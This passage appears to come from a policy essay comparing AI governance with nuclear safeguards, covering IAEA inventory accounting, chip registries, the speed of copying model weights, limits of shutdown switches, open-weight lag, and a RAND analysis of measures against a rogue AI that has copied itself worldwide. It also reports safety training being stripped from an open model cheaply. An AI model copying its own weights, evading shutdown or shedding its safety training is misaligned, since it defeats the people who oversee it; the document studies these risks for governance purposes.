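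Much of this information already exists inside the companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that publishing what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publishing the data, but not against giving them to a regulator in confidence, as banks do with their supervisors.

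## Whether the hazard can be located and kept apart from ordinary use

Even with good data and plenty of time, a regulator still has to find the dangerous AI systems and stop them without stopping the ordinary ones. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that keep civilian nuclear material out of bombs, are probably the best example of governments learning to locate a hazard, and several proposals for an international AI agency are modeled on them.

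### How inspectors keep track of plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, and inspectors call uranium highly enriched once the share reaches 20 percent.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount with which a country might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which a country would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

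A bomb can be made with less than the IAEA's "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. It is chronically short of money, so its choice of figure is partly political.

Inspectors also have to notice a diversion in time. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set a goal of detecting one within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. But plutonium that is already metal takes only 7 to 10 days, so a country that diverted some just after a monthly inspection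 could finish the parts before the next one. The agency now adapts its plans to each country.

The basic method is bookkeeping:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 102, the missing 8 kilograms are one significant quantity. Large plants are harder to check, because a 1 percent measurement error on 8,000 kilograms a year comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore adds cameras and seals and watches for tricks such as dummy fuel rods or material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection.

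Bookkeeping works only for material that inspectors know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and after its discovery the IAEA gained wider powers to look for undeclared material. Such material is easier to find because it has signatures that instruments can measure. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that inspectors can expose a secret site from tiny traces.

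### Why the bookkeeping fails for model weights

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. That is 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits a second, so copying the model takes

8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. In the month that the IAEA allowed itself to notice missing plutonium, the same line could carry more than 3,000 copies.

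Faster inspections wouldn't reveal the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inventory check like those used for nuclear material would find nothing missing, however many copies a thief had made. A disk containing stolen weights also emits nothing that a border detector could pick up. The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material once a country has used it up or diluted it beyond recovery, but running a model doesn't use it up.

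Developers can at least slow the copying. If a company limits the data leaving the computers that hold its weights to 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes 800,000 seconds, or more than nine days, which gives its security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits. The limits can't be too tight, because answers to customers have to leave the same computers, and they don't stop someone from walking out with a disk. A legal duty to adopt them would still help keep secret weights in a known place, but it would do nothing for published weights.

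### Chips as the uranium of AI

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested that AI needed something like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis, writing for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, replied that the model wouldn't work because nuclear weapons require special materials, whereas AI is software that companies increasingly design for mass use.

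Belfield (2024) answers in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only the finished model is intangible. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of equipment and electricity. If past trends continue, he expects the largest training run of 2030 to use tens of millions of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100 and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Epoch AI put the largest data centre operating in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts, nearly a fifth of that. A company could hardly hide such a site from satellites or from its electricity supplier.

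Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor large training runs and help more countries benefit from AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to cooperate. Governments would start by giving every such chip a unique identity and listing it in a registry, then add random audits. He expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Some of his starting points no longer exist, including the American executive order on reporting large training runs, which Trump revoked.

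Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium in more detail. Mines and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, which centrifuges enrich for a reactor or, with further enrichment, for a bomb. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which are used to train a model that may be dangerous. (Strictly, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing.) Chipmaking is also more concentrated. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers produce each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control because they could help make a bomb, but some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Data-centre AI chips made up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so inspectors could ignore nearly all computers.

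In one respect chips would be easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects and involve no measurement error. Suppose that 1 percent of the chips in a large registry have gone missing and that inspectors look for n of them at random. The chance that they discover at least one gap is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The IAEA's standard for a "high" probability of detection is 90 percent. Reaching it here takes 230 checks, whether the registry lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. An owner could still borrow chips from another site for the day, as can happen with nuclear fuel, so inspectors would have to confirm each chip's identity as well as its presence.

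Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them as they can uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many, so an inspector learns much less about an owner's intentions from finding a large training run than from finding highly enriched uranium. Countries that can't buy chips will also try to make their own, and if they succeed, the suppliers lose their control.

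Some dangerous models may need few chips to train. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing that GPT-4 did. A specialised model of that size might help someone design a virus, and rules that cover only the largest training runs would not apply to it.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem for general models. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in three years. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will keep needing more computing power, because developers use each gain in efficiency to train something better. So control over chips may keep working for the most capable models but gradually stop working for less capable ones.

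Publishing a model's weights creates a problem with no nuclear parallel. A government that obtains a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium, and this has stopped many would-be nuclear powers. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the hard part, training the model, because a company has already done it.

### How far a switch would reach

Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each can hold the trillion-parameter model. The two servers would fit in an office building and together use about 20 kilowatts, 1/250,000 of the power Belfield expects the largest training run to need.

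A switch that reaches most data centres may therefore leave many copies of the model running. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and governments can shut down data centres holding 90 percent of them. The remaining million chips could run 62,500 copies. This hardly matters if the copies are answering questions for hobbyists, but one criminal group would need only a few.

Safety training cannot substitute for a switch in an open-weight model, because people can remove it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had published. The altered model then answered most harmful requests.

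How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, wrote that many models one generation behind the frontier were free to download. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. By late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and ranked it first among open-weight models. The gap varies a good deal, as the best closed models had scored 53 earlier that month.

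Points don't convert directly into months, but a lag of three months to a year seems a fair guess. During that time, governments could in principle shut off a dangerous new ability by acting against a handful of companies, but afterwards they probably couldn't. Sastry and colleagues suggest that control over computing may delay an ability's spread rather than prevent it, and that society should use the delay to prepare. A few months would help much more against a model that is good at hacking than against one that helps design viruses, since repairing software is quicker than producing vaccines.

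If a company tests a dangerous model privately for six months before releasing it, outsiders may learn of the model only a few months before an open-weight equivalent appears, even if open-weight models lag by close to a year. This is another reason for developers to tell regulators about new abilities before release.

### If a system had already spread

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take, alone and at short notice, against a hostile AI system that had copied itself around the world. The country could set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics on the ground, try to shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the hostile one.

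Vermeer finds that an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and hunter programs are all unlikely to be reliable. Ordinary buildings weaken a pulse, and nobody can predict how many computers would survive it. The pulse could also destroy the power grids that people would need in order to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war. The internet has so many routes and operators that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, yet it would still cut off essential services. Hunter programs are speculative and could get out of control themselves.

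Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before any such crisis and, above all, prevent it. In his extreme scenario, the AI can survive without human maintenance and threatens people everywhere. Uuk and colleagues found only mixed evidence that today's models can copy themselves and keep running independently. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. Local measures are far cheaper and safer, but they work only while somebody knows which data centres to cut off.

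### Warheads, toasters and a product for everyone

A regulator with a complete list of AI systems still wouldn't know which uses to stop. Guards at a nuclear weapons depot can turn the public away, but an AI company needs the public as customers. Suppose a company has 100 million customers, 100 of whom are planning something terrible. If its monitoring program catches 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people. The IAEA can tolerate a false alarm rate of up to 5 percent in its accounting tests because its inspectors cover a limited number of sites and can investigate each discrepancy.

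Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use and that AI does not. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade. But a model that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and the model has no separate mode for each use. They would therefore focus more on limiting what governments do with AI than on limiting who has it. Their precedent is the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without reducing either navy's fleet.

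In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has uses in almost every industry. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters most in world politics as a weapon. They also argue that suppliers cannot withhold any AI input the way they withhold plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already get them into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. They add that even one old-fashioned bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

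The point about smuggling is weaker than it sounds, because a few thousand smuggled chips can run many copies of a model but can't train one that needs millions. Horowitz and Kahn are right that this advantage in training won't last if China catches up in chipmaking. Their argument that AI's value comes gradually partly supports controls on frontier AI, since it implies that losing track of an older model does much less harm than losing track of a bomb. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever builds it first a lasting advantage.

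Critics of the nuclear model don't necessarily want less regulation. Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies like the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis also like the FDA's approach of releasing products in stages, and they favor an international panel that would gather evidence as the UN's climate panel does. They wrote in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The break-ins of 2026 were not catastrophes, but they make that position harder to defend.

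The comparison with electricity goes further and casts doubt on whether AI should have its own rules at all. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) imagines a government in 1900 setting up a Department of Electricity to write a single code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters, which would have been a hopeless task. Governments instead put wiring rules into building codes and rules about shocks into product safety law, and no general electricity code covers the whole economy. On this view, the authorities that already regulate banks, factories and delivery vans should update their own rules for AI.

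The magazine contrasts this with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1946 oversaw nearly everything nuclear, from bombs to power stations. It reports that many energy analysts blame this centralisation, and the bureaucracy that followed, for the slow licensing of new reactors. The commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, much the same pair of duties that Belfield would give his AI agency. Congress split the commission up in 1974 largely because those duties conflicted.

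The electricity comparison is persuasive for most uses of AI. A bank can discriminate in its lending with or without AI, and a banking regulator understands loans better than an AI regulator would. But governments also regulate electricity itself, where companies generate it and send it through the grid. A failure there can black out every house and factory at once, and safety rules for toasters would not prevent it. A frontier model is more like the power station than the toaster, because thousands of companies build products on it, and those products share its faults. The magazine admits that its argument would fail if machines everywhere turned on people together, which it regards as science fiction.

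The line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology has also been less clear than either side tends to assume. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay. Iran, for instance, enriched uranium for years while insisting that its purposes were peaceful. Governments settled such questions through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. In the 1940s and 1950s, several of the people involved doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading at all.

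The 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium is a convention. Uranium doesn't change abruptly at 20 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90, but inspectors need a number. Lawmakers could similarly agree on an amount of training compute above which a model needs special oversight, without assuming that every model below it is safe. They would have to revise their number much more often, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays the same.
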